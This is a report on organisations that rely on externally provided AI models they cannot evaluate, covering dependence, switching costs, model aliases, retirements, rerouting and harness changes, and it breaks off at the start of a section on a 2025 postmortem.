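# Organisational dependence on AI systems whose updates staff cannot evaluate

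## What does it mean to depend on an AI system one cannot evaluate?

Many organisations now run part of their daily work on AI models that another company trains, hosts and updates. An insurer may use a model to read claims, and a hospital may use one to draft discharge letters. The provider, the company that trains or serves the model, decides when to replace it with a new version. The deploying organisation, which uses the model in its own work, then has to find out whether the new version does that work as well as the old one. Some can do this, but others have no staff with the skill or time to check, so they take the new version on trust.

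Financial regulators have begun to measure how much their industry relies on AI from outside suppliers. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, though most of these were still testing it. They relied heavily on outside suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that third parties supplied a third of the firms' AI applications, up from 17% two years earlier.

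### Dependence and evaluation capacity

An organisation depends on an AI system to the extent that its work would stop or get worse if the system disappeared or changed. Disappearance is easier to picture, because someone would have to work out who will do the job by hand and how long that can go on. A changed system still answers as quickly and fluently as before, but some of its answers are different. A plan that covers only outages does not prepare the organisation for this kind of change.

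EU law has a similar pair of ideas. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs how financial firms manage their technology, defines a "critical or important function" partly by what its disruption would do to the firm's finances and services. The definition, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, also includes any function whose "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial services law. The word "defective" covers a function that keeps running but runs badly.

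An organisation depends more on an AI system when the work is more important and harder to get done another way. A firm that uses a model throughout its work, but whose staff could take that work back within a week, depends on it less than a firm that uses a model for one essential task nobody else can do. So it makes more sense to assess dependence task by task than for a whole organisation. When the Bank of England asked firms to rate their AI applications by their effect on the business, they rated 62% low and 16% high, with high ratings most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance.

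Evaluation capacity is an organisation's ability to tell good output from bad in its own field. It requires people who can recognise a right answer, data to check against (such as past cases with known outcomes) and time to check. An organisation can lack any one of these even if it has the others, and its staff can lose the skill through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling.

Technical knowledge of AI is separate from the ability to evaluate an AI system's output. A data scientist who can explain how a language model produces text may not know whether £4,000 is a fair settlement for a collapsed ceiling, while a claims assessor with twenty years' experience who has never heard of a model's parameters may see immediately that the figure is wrong.

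### Three kinds of ignorance

Saying that an organisation "doesn't understand its AI" can mean that staff don't know how the model works inside, don't know what has changed in it, or can't tell whether its output is right. People often confuse these problems, but the differences matter a lot when judging an update.

People who use an AI model normally don't know how it works inside. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and even specialists can only partly trace an answer back to them. In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they had a complete understanding. The Bank attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of third-party models.

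Anyone can check a kitchen scale by putting a known kilogram on it, without knowing how the scale works. Any black box can be checked in the same way, as long as someone has a reference to check it against. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tested seven of Anthropic's Claude models through the ordinary web interface, without access to the weights or even to exact version numbers. They wrote 25 programming prompts and set conditions for each, such as that the code had to pass certain tests or that the output had to be valid JSON, a strict data format that other software can read. They ran every prompt three to five times. From the outputs alone, they could tell that one model had written JavaScript instead of Python, that another had wrapped its results in extra metadata, and that code for database queries and for logging users in had held up well across versions.

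The researchers did this small trial largely by hand and call it exploratory, so it doesn't establish how often such faults occur. It does show that the method works even when testers can't see inside the system. But Chishti and colleagues concede that a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and that they had no principled way of knowing what they had left out. An engineer who understood the mechanism might foresee a failure that no test case contains, so tests run without that understanding offer less assurance.

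Not knowing what has changed is more unsettling. In *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, the nonprofit tairc imagines a public agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have altered the model, revised a safety policy or changed which tools the model can reach. The answers may also vary by chance, as they do in most such systems, or the agency's test may be flawed. Without a record of versions, the agency can't choose between these explanations. Chishti and colleagues had a similar problem when a database function from one model passed all their tests, then failed a check for safe encoding the next day. They suspected a silent update, in which a model's behaviour changes without notice to users while its name stays the same, but they say an outsider can't easily tell such a change from normal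 randomness.

tairc argues that the missing record does lasting harm, because the agency no longer knows which of its earlier findings still hold. That seems right. The agency also doesn't know when to test again, or whether to take the problem to its provider or to its own software team. Yet if its staff know the correct answers, and have kept Friday's output, they can mark both sets and see which system did better on those questions. Repeated runs will show how much of the gap is chance. The cause stays unknown, but they have a verdict.

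Suppose the staff compare Friday's answers with Monday's, see that they differ, and cannot tell which are better. Inspecting the weights wouldn't help them much, and neither would a full release note, since it describes what the provider did and not how well the result suits the agency's files. Every way of comparing two versions needs a person or a procedure that can mark an answer right or wrong. Without one, the comparison yields only a list of differences. This third kind of ignorance is the only one that prevents the organisation from judging an update, at least until it can rely on someone else's judgement.

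This problem is more serious in some fields than in others. The programming trial went smoothly because a computer can run code to check whether it works. Most insurance claims and legal opinions cannot be checked this way. Finding the right answer requires either someone who knows the field or later events, which can take years to happen and sometimes never do.

The survey figures on "understanding" are therefore a poor guide to how many firms can't tell right output from wrong. The Bank of England asked firms how well they understood the technologies they had installed, and 34% reported complete understanding while 46% reported partial understanding. A firm that reported complete understanding may have nobody who checks the output, and one that reported partial understanding may check it very well.

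### From provider to deploying organisation

A third company often sits between a model's provider and the people who use the model. The provider (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are large ones) trains the model and runs it on servers. A software vendor pays for access and builds a product on top, such as a program for handling claims. The deploying organisation buys the product, and its staff see the vendor's logo and may never learn whose model is behind it. Other organisations build their own application. In a survey, EIOPA found insurers both buying finished products and building on models that someone else had already trained. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the survey, 21% of insurers said they retrained a model on internal data, a process called fine-tuning. A further 27% used the model as it came, without fine-tuning it or connecting it to their own documents.

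The more companies there are between an AI developer and the organisation using its model, the harder it is for news of changes to reach that organisation. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is withdrawing, says it will email a model's active customers before withdrawing it. If an insurer or hospital uses the model through a vendor, the vendor is the customer who gets the email, and the insurer or hospital depends on the vendor to pass on the news.

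Each company in the chain also adds something to the harness, the software around a model, including its instructions, default settings, memory and tools. Users always use a model through a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can matter. It reports results for the model GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI systems have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised the record. The same model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's.

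OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, and ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, had deliberately chosen a plain harness to keep comparisons between companies fair. But ARC Prize's later *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a gap, with that newer model scoring 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The benchmark uses puzzle games, so nobody should expect gaps this large in office work such as processing claims files. Still, an organisation whose results have changed can't assume that the model is the cause. It needs to test the model and harness together, as its staff use them.

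The vendor or the organisation's own programmers write the model's name into their software. That name can refer to a snapshot, a dated version whose weights the provider says it will not alter, or it can be an alias, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot. Google advises most businesses to use a specific "stable" model, which usually doesn't change, but it also offers aliases ending in "latest", which it moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that carries Google's release notes, records that Google switched the alias "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. Software that used the alias got a new model that day without anyone editing its code.

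Staff can't always tell an alias from a snapshot by its name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which looks like the next in the series, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights fixed, but it can change the systems around them, including the safety classifiers that screen requests, and it warns that this occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. Each snapshot also has a retirement date, after which the provider no longer serves it, so even an organisation that has avoided every other kind of change will eventually have to move to a new version.

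### Four cases

Dependence and evaluation capacity vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| Dependence | Evaluation capacity | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A craft shop has a model translate its newsletter into Japanese for a dozen customers abroad. Nobody in the shop reads Japanese, and little happens if the translation gets worse. |
| Low | High | A solicitor has a model draft routine letters that she could write herself in ten minutes. She notices a bad draft at once and rewrites it. |
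| High | High | A software company has a model write most of its code. Thousands of automatic tests and a team of engineers check the code before customers get it. |
| High | Low | A clinic has a model assign the billing codes for every patient visit, and the two clerks who used to do this have left. A worse version goes unnoticed until an auditor calls. |

This report is about organisations that, like the clinic, depend heavily on an AI system and have little capacity to evaluate it. The craft shop is no better at evaluating its system, but has little to lose from a bad update. The software company would suffer at least as much as the clinic, but would probably notice the problem within a day. Real organisations fall somewhere between these cases, and an organisation's position can vary with the task. The clinic's doctors, for example, may be excellent judges of the letters that the same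 model drafts for them.

### An invented insurer

Suppose a home insurer receives 1,000 claims a month. A model compares each claim file with the policy and decides whether to pay, and how much. Staff recheck the 200 decisions on unusual claims, meaning those involving a rare cause of damage, missing paperwork or a very large sum. The other 800 go out unchecked. A decision counts as right if an experienced assessor with the same file and policy would have reached it.

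The insurer had a good reason for dividing the work like this. When it first brought in the model, its assessors checked everything and found that the mistakes fell among the unusual claims, so they spent their time on those. Many real systems have a similar design. The Bank of England found some automation of decisions in 55% of AI applications, and classed 24% of those as "semi-autonomous", with people stepping in for critical or ambiguous decisions. The invented insurer is further along than most European ones, though, since EIOPA describes an industry that is still mostly experimenting and keeps strong human oversight.

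The insurer depends heavily on the model, because a team with time to recheck 200 claims can't suddenly assess 1,000. Its capacity to evaluate the model is uneven. For each of the 200 unusual claims, an assessor forms her own view and can compare it with the model's. She could judge an ordinary claim the same way, but she never receives one, so nobody checks the model on four-fifths of the insurer's decisions. The assessors chose which claims to recheck based on the mistakes of one version of the model, and the provider is about to replace that version.

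## How do organisations become dependent on AI models?

Most organisations probably become dependent on AI models gradually, because each step has a good reason behind it. The managers of the invented insurer approved a trial, then a series of small changes that made the model more useful. Two years later their claims department could not run without it, although they had never decided to depend on it.

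### From trial to routine

The insurer begins by testing a model on 100 old claims. Its assessors compare the model's decisions with their own and are happy with the results. The trial costs little, and the insurer could drop the model the next day without customers noticing. The insurer can also judge the model well, because its assessors still decide claims all day.

Programmers then start fitting the software to the model. They write a prompt (the instructions sent to the model with every claim) and change it whenever the model gets something wrong. If the model repeatedly fails to subtract the excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays), they add a sentence telling it to do so. They write code that extracts the payment figure from where this model usually puts it, and automatic tests for the mistakes this model usually makes. Another model might always subtract the excess but put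 the payment figure somewhere else.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) quotes Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, who said that engineers tailor their software to the model they started with, and then a new one "just maybe acts differently". PayPal went further and fine-tuned a small, fast model on its own examples for an agent that helps shoppers find products. Before customers saw the agent, fine-tuning had improved its accuracy, but not by enough. PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model.

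Next, the insurer's managers change how people work. They promise customers a decision within two days, which only the model can deliver, and they stop replacing assessors who leave. Business advice encourages such changes. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that the companies gaining most from AI have redesigned their workflows around it instead of inserting it into existing ones. Only about 6% of respondents belonged to this group, and a survey can't show that the redesign caused the gains. But if the advice is sound, the organisations that benefit most from AI would also find it hardest to remove.

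Most organisations don't seem to have redesigned roles or cut staff because of AI. Big Technology, a technology newsletter, cites a study by the research firm Gartner in which 25% of procurement leaders had redesigned roles because of AI. In McKinsey's survey the previous year, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but only about half that share now say it did.

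An organisation usually loses its manual process without anyone deciding to end it. The insurer's old table of repair costs goes out of date, and the person who used to share out the morning's claims takes another job. The remaining assessors may also lose some of their skill. Until then, an organisation can still go back, and many do. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, the communications company Sinch found that 74% of large enterprises had withdrawn an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. A rollback may last an afternoon or be permanent, so the figure is weak evidence of how much work the firms could take back by hand.

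Some organisations skip all these steps because the model arrives inside software they already use. Suppose the insurer's software vendor adds an AI summary to the top of every claim file. Assessors start reading the summary instead of the file, and soon they depend on a model that nobody at the insurer chose or tested. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports on a study of 3,044 corporate computing environments by Snyk, which sells security software. Nearly half of the companies had declared no AI models in their own code but used AI through outside services, packages and tools. Their programmers may have picked many of those tools deliberately, so the study doesn't show how many models were unchosen, but it does show that a company can't find out what it depends on by listing only the models declared in its own code.

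### How many organisations use AI?

Estimates of how many organisations use AI vary widely. According to the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

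The two surveys describe different populations. The Census Bureau's sample represents all American businesses, most of which are small, while about a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on Census data from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18% of firms used AI, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, 50% to 60% used AI.

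Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether a survey asks firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms with a survey of individuals in which about 41% said they used generative AI for work. Older Census figures are lower partly because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

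Counts of firms that use AI don't measure dependence, since a firm that uses a model to tidy up emails counts the same as one that uses it to settle claims. McKinsey's survey comes a little closer because it measures how widely organisations use AI. In it, 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier, and 56% said it used AI in three or more business functions. The share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% at large organisations but stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

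### Switching costs and hold-up

A switching cost is what a buyer loses by changing suppliers, beyond the new supplier's price. *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, by the economist Paul Klemperer (1995), traces these costs to a buyer's wish for its next purchase to work with its earlier investments. Switching costs give sellers a reason to charge new customers little and existing ones more. The insurer's prompt, code and tests are investments of this kind.

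Before signing a contract, a buyer can choose among many suppliers. It then spends money on things that are worth much less with any other supplier, such as boilers designed for the coal from one mine. Economists call this relationship-specific investment. Once the buyer has made it, the other suppliers no longer compete on equal terms, a change that Oliver Williamson called the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). This creates the hold-up problem, in which the supplier can demand better terms because the buyer would lose its investment by leaving.

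As an invented example, suppose the insurer pays its provider £2 per claim, and a rival offers an equally good model at the same price. Moving to the rival would cost £48,000 in programmers' and assessors' time, or £2 for each of the 24,000 claims the insurer expects over the next two years. The current provider could therefore raise its price to almost £4 before the insurer would save money by leaving. At the time of the trial, the insurer would have chosen the rival if the provider had charged more than £2.

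Williamson counted people's knowledge among these investments when it is worth more in one relationship than elsewhere. The insurer's assessors, for example, know which claims their current model tends to get wrong. Learning this took weeks of careful reading, and the knowledge may be worth little with another provider's model. It doesn't appear in the software, so a manager adding up the cost of switching providers could easily leave it out.

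So far, though, there is little sign of providers exploiting their customers' dependence to raise prices. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it priced the model 20% below the version it replaced, according to Marshall. Providers compete hard for new customers, and one that sells to thousands of companies from a public price list can't easily raise the price for a single insurer. Large customers with negotiated contracts may be more exposed to price increases, especially when they renew.

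The insurer probably has more to fear from the provider's timetable. A power station keeps the value of its boilers as long as it stays with its mine, but an insurer that stays with its provider still loses part of its investment, because the provider will eventually retire the snapshot the insurer built around, on a date the provider chooses. Suppose the insurer handles 12,000 claims a year and spends £12,000 each year moving to the same provider's next version. Each claim then costs £1 more, although the insurer hasn't changed supplier and the provider hasn't raised its price. The provider gains nothing from the insurer's extra work, so this isn't hold-up in Williamson's sense.

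### What happens when companies change models

In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a system already in use within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those respondents, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond swapping the model, 36% said more than a month, and 13% said it took almost no effort.

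Of the respondents whose companies had changed models, 55% said the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The other 45% said either that performance had dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they had gone back to the original model.

A company that reworked its application may have ended up with a better system than before, so the 45% figure doesn't mean that 45% of new models were worse. The 55% figure may also be unreliable because it is based on respondents' reports about their own systems. A company that can't tell good output from bad could easily report that nothing had got worse.

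The survey series is also fairly small. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports 101 self-selected respondents for the June round. For August, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) counts 162 companies that named a main platform for coordinating their agents. If the October round was of similar size, roughly 50 to 75 people described a change of model, and chance alone could shift the 45% by more than ten percentage points either way. The survey supports the claim that changing models often takes weeks, but not a precise estimate of how often.

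Data from Vercel, a company that sells tools to software developers, seem to show the opposite. Vercel runs a gateway, software that passes requests from applications to whichever AI model the customer names. Its November 2026 report put a model's half-life at about six weeks, with use peaking within four weeks of launch, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. More than half of requests to language models went to models less than two months old. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that within a month of a model's peak in use, three in four of the teams using it had moved to another.

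Teams can abandon a model within weeks, even though replacing one takes weeks of work, partly because the work comes after the switch. With a gateway, a programmer can point an application at a new model by editing one line. Testing whether the application still works and repairing it take much longer. Tetrate, a company whose software picks a model for each request, told VentureBeat that its customers start by trying automatic selection with a single team, and make it their default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

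The two sources also count different things. VentureBeat asked about models inside applications that companies kept running, while Vercel counts everything that passes through its gateway. Vercel's figures therefore include programmers trying out a new model for writing code, and companies that build a new application on the latest model without changing their old ones. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, told VentureBeat that in an open-source coding challenge he would happily let a small model finish what a larger one had started, but that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

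Clubic points out that Vercel's customers also don't represent the whole market, and that they use the gateway largely because it makes switching between models easy. The busiest customers may not have a main model. In an earlier edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, high-volume workloads used more than 30 different models on average.

Some old models remain in use even on this gateway. If use of a model halved every six weeks, less than 1% of it would remain after a year. Yet TechRadar lists Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, among the most widely used paid models a year later, with 20% of teams still using it. The average half-life can be short even when some applications have never been moved to a newer model. Traffic data also cannot show how many of the teams that did move checked their results first.

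### One provider or AI in general?

An organisation may be able to replace any one provider and still be unable to work without AI. Many large companies have reduced their dependence on a single provider. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 81% of the 100 large companies surveyed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median company in a VentureBeat survey ran three platforms for coordinating AI agents, partly to avoid being tied to one vendor.

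An organisation with three AI providers may still have no backup. If the insurer uses one company's model for claims, another's for letters and a third's for writing software, it depends on all three, and a bad update from any of them will harm its work. A second provider helps only if its model can do the same task and someone has shown that it does the task well. a16z says that switching costs are rising. It also found that many OpenAI customers were staying with older models because these "work well enough", though a16z has invested in OpenAI and so has an interest in portraying its customers as loyal.

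Executives may underestimate the work of changing AI vendor. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications and switching between models, surveyed 500 executives and found that 89% believed they could change vendor within four weeks. Among VentureBeat's respondents, who had changed models but perhaps not always vendors, 36% said it took over a month. The surveys covered different people, but the comparison suggests that some of the executives are too optimistic. Zapier also found that 47% of its respondents expected the end of their AI services to disrupt key business functions.

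Teams can change models without changing providers. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that nine in ten teams using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway used it less in August 2026. More of them moved to Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, than to any other, and Anthropic kept 64% of all spending on the gateway that month. But Clubic reports that by Vercel's November edition Anthropic's share had fallen to about 32%.

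An organisation can avoid being tied to a provider's timetable by running its own copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It then decides when to replace the model. Such models handled 56% of the text passing through Vercel's gateway in August, though they accounted for 14% of the spending. Many of the customers using them probably rent them from a hosting company, which can withdraw them too. Even running its own copy does not make an organisation less dependent on AI itself.

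Organisations that use AI to build software instead of buying it rely less on software vendors but more on the model that writes their code. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because AI coding agents could help build it in-house.

### Absorptive capacity

How well an organisation can use a new model depends partly on what its staff already know. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described this idea in general form in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. This ability depends mostly on the related knowledge the firm already has. A chemical company that does its own research will understand a rival's discovery sooner than one that doesn't, even if that research has produced nothing it can sell.

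Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms often build the capacity to evaluate and use outside knowledge as a by-product of other work. They also argued that a firm can't just buy this capacity when it needs it, because some of the knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and customers. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing in this capacity may fall so far behind that it no longer recognises which developments matter, and so sees no reason to start again.

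They tested their theory on research spending by American manufacturers, so applying it to insurers and language models is an analogy, but it fits fairly well. The capacity to evaluate a new model is largely the first part of their definition, the ability to recognise the value of something from outside. The insurer used to get that ability at no extra cost, because people who decide claims every day learn what a good decision looks like. Once the model decides most claims, the insurer has to pay for that knowledge separately, and managers looking for savings may not see what the money buys.

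A lack of knowledge can also push an organisation towards outside suppliers. Companies in the a16z survey gave limited in-house AI talent as one reason for preferring proprietary models to open ones. Their answer concerned technical staff, but a company may also lack people who can judge a claim.

In the insurer's trial, comparing the model with the assessors on 100 old claims took hardly any extra work, because the assessors had already decided those claims. Making the same comparison for the next version on this year's ordinary claims would now mean taking assessors off the unusual claims and paying them to decide ordinary ones by hand.

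## In what ways does a model change under its users?

The insurer can compare two versions of its model only if someone there knows the model has changed. Providers announce some changes months ahead. Others happen under the same model name while the customer's software runs as usual, and a few are accidents that the provider itself learns about from complaints.

Programmers can guard against some of these changes by pinning the model, which means naming a dated snapshot in their software instead of an alias. Pinning keeps the weights the same for as long as the provider serves them, but the filters, harness and servers around them can still change.

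| What happens | What users see | Does pinning protect them? | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider points an alias to new weights | Different answers under the same name | Yes | About two weeks for Google's "latest" aliases |
| The provider retires a model | Errors, until someone names another model | Only until the retirement date | At least 60 days at Anthropic, usually three to six months at OpenAI, about two weeks for early "preview" models |
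| The provider reroutes requests to a successor | Different answers, and perhaps a different bill | No | Up to a month at Google, sometimes none |
| The provider alters a safety filter | More refusals, or fewer | No | No standard period |
| A router starts choosing models differently | Changes in speed or quality | Yes, if the product lets the customer name one model | No standard period |
| The provider or vendor changes the harness | Different style, effort or tools | No | Varies widely |
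| The servers develop a fault | Occasional bad answers | No | None |

### New weights behind an alias

The provider moves an alias by editing a list on its servers that matches names to sets of weights. The next request goes to the new weights, and staff can see only a change in the answers, which they may not notice.

On 21 January 2026, Google pointed the alias "gemini-pro-latest" to Gemini 3 Pro Preview and "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A preview is an early release that the provider may withdraw at short notice. On 26 February, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It did so eleven days later and redirected the model's name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's forum, promises at least two weeks' notice. Customers who had specified Gemini 3 Pro Preview by name, perhaps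 to avoid the "latest" alias, also got the new model.

Pinning a model works only if the pinned name refers to fixed weights. On Google Cloud, for example, "gemini-2.0-flash" was an alias for "gemini-2.0-flash-001".

### Retirement

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that still works but has a retirement date. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring models it has released publicly. It notified developers of Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November, 14 months after the snapshot's date. The model's undated name stopped working too. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days after announcing its retirement.

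OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. On 11 June 2026 it gave notice that the first GPT-5 models would shut down on 11 December. Its schedule doesn't always match this policy, as it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October to 14 January.

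Some customers found the GPT-5 notice hard to interpret. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a company using a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini asked whether the alias would also be shut down, since the notice listed only snapshots. OpenAI's full list gives the alias and the snapshot the same shutdown date.

Six months is also less time than it sounds, because the recommended replacement can change during that period. In mid-2026, according to Private DevOps (2026), OpenAI was directing GPT-5 users to GPT-5.5. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 could still move to it, but would probably have to move again sooner than if it had switched to GPT-6.1 Sol.

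A model's retirement is harder on customers who fine-tuned it, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the original. From 6 January 2027, even its active customers won't be able to fine-tune new ones through its self-service platform. After that date, an insurer that had trained an OpenAI model on its own claims would lose that version in a shutdown and be unable to train another on the platform.

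An organisation that uses a model through another company may lose it much earlier than the developer's schedule suggests. GitHub (2026), which sells the programming assistant Copilot, gave a month's notice that it would drop Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, three months before Anthropic retired it. *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from T-Systems, a German IT company that resells models, gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic says it won't retire that model before July 2027.

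Even a single company can give different retirement dates for the same model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left the ChatGPT app on 11 March 2026, but programmers can use it until April 2027 through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* began when a customer found one Google page with no shutdown date for that model and another that gave 20 October 2026.

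A model can become unavailable before its published shutdown date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, customers describe the model suddenly returning a "no longer available" error months early. One said their application was completely offline. The model soon came back, and the outage was apparently a mistake by Google.

When a provider retires a model, the software that uses it stops working. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from a company whose product links applications together, warns customers that any automation still using the two retiring models will fail. The failure is disruptive, but it forces somebody to choose a new model. After the retirement, an organisation can no longer run the old version beside the new one, so it has to compare them during the notice period or rely on saved answers. Sixty days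 should be enough for most, but it leaves little spare time for companies that take over a month to change models.

### Automatic rerouting

Google often continues to accept an old model's name but sends the requests to a different model, so customers don't get an error. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had released 3.7 Flash for general use only eight weeks earlier, at an introductory price due to last until the end of the year. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning of the switch, though the company may have emailed customers.

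The retirement of the older Gemini 2.5 models was more confusing. In June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as their earliest shutdown date and recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September, Google said that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice. But according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, Google deprecated two of them on 2 November. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

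Customers whose requests are rerouted to a successor model pay that model's price. Google also warned that the new models handle some settings differently, so software written for the old ones could still break. Customers who had followed the June advice and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but hadn't yet switched, ended up on a different model that they might never have tried.

The same thing is about to happen to a much newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google released it on 13 October and announced on 1 December that requests to Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. The two models cost the same per token (a word or part of a word, the unit providers charge by). But Carbon can use more tokens to work through a complex task, which makes those requests slower and more expensive.

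Rerouting turns a pinned model name into an alias, so an organisation can follow the usual advice to name a specific stable model and still get a different one without changing its code. Google announced each change in its release notes, but an insurer whose software vendor buys the model would probably not see them.

### Filters, routers and harnesses

Providers usually run safety filters alongside a model. A common kind is a classifier, often a smaller model, which reads each request or answer and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. The provider blocks anything that scores above a threshold. If it retrains the classifier or lowers the threshold, some requests that used to pass will be blocked. The insurer might find that it no longer gets answers on a few arson claims because the files describe how somebody started a fire.

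Pinning a model version doesn't prevent changes to its filters, and the notice periods for retirement don't cover those changes either. Changing filters without notice is reasonable in urgent cases, since a provider that discovers people using its model to do harm shouldn't wait 60 days to stop them.

A router is a program that picks a model for each request, typically sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Suppose the insurer's vendor installs a router that sends 300 of the 1,000 monthly claims to the smaller of two models, and later raises the number to 500. The smaller model now decides 200 more claims a month, although neither model has changed. The insurer's staff may not be able to tell which claims these are unless the vendor records which model handled each one.

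Changes to the harness can be just as hard to spot. A vendor might add an instruction to keep answers short, and the model might then leave out the reasons for its decisions. Changes of this kind caused a decline that users noticed in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in spring 2026.

Google's Antigravity agent, which writes code and browses the web on Google's servers, shows how much one update can change. On 17 September 2026 Google released a new version and said it would shut down the old one on 5 October. The old agent rewrote a whole file to edit it, while the new one replaces selected lines and has its own tools for searching files. Customers who used only the agent's final answer had to change one name, but those who ran its tools on their own computers had to adapt their software. On 12 November, Google made the newly released Gemini 4 Hydrogen the agent's default model.

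Providers also withdraw settings and tools. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and programmers often set it low to make answers more repeatable. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October rejects any request that includes it. OpenAI set 30 November as the closing date for its Evals tools, which customers used to grade their models' outputs. Some organisations may have had to replace their testing software just as they were preparing to test a new model.

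### The faults of August and September 2025

A provider can also accidentally make a model worse without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened to several Claude models at once.

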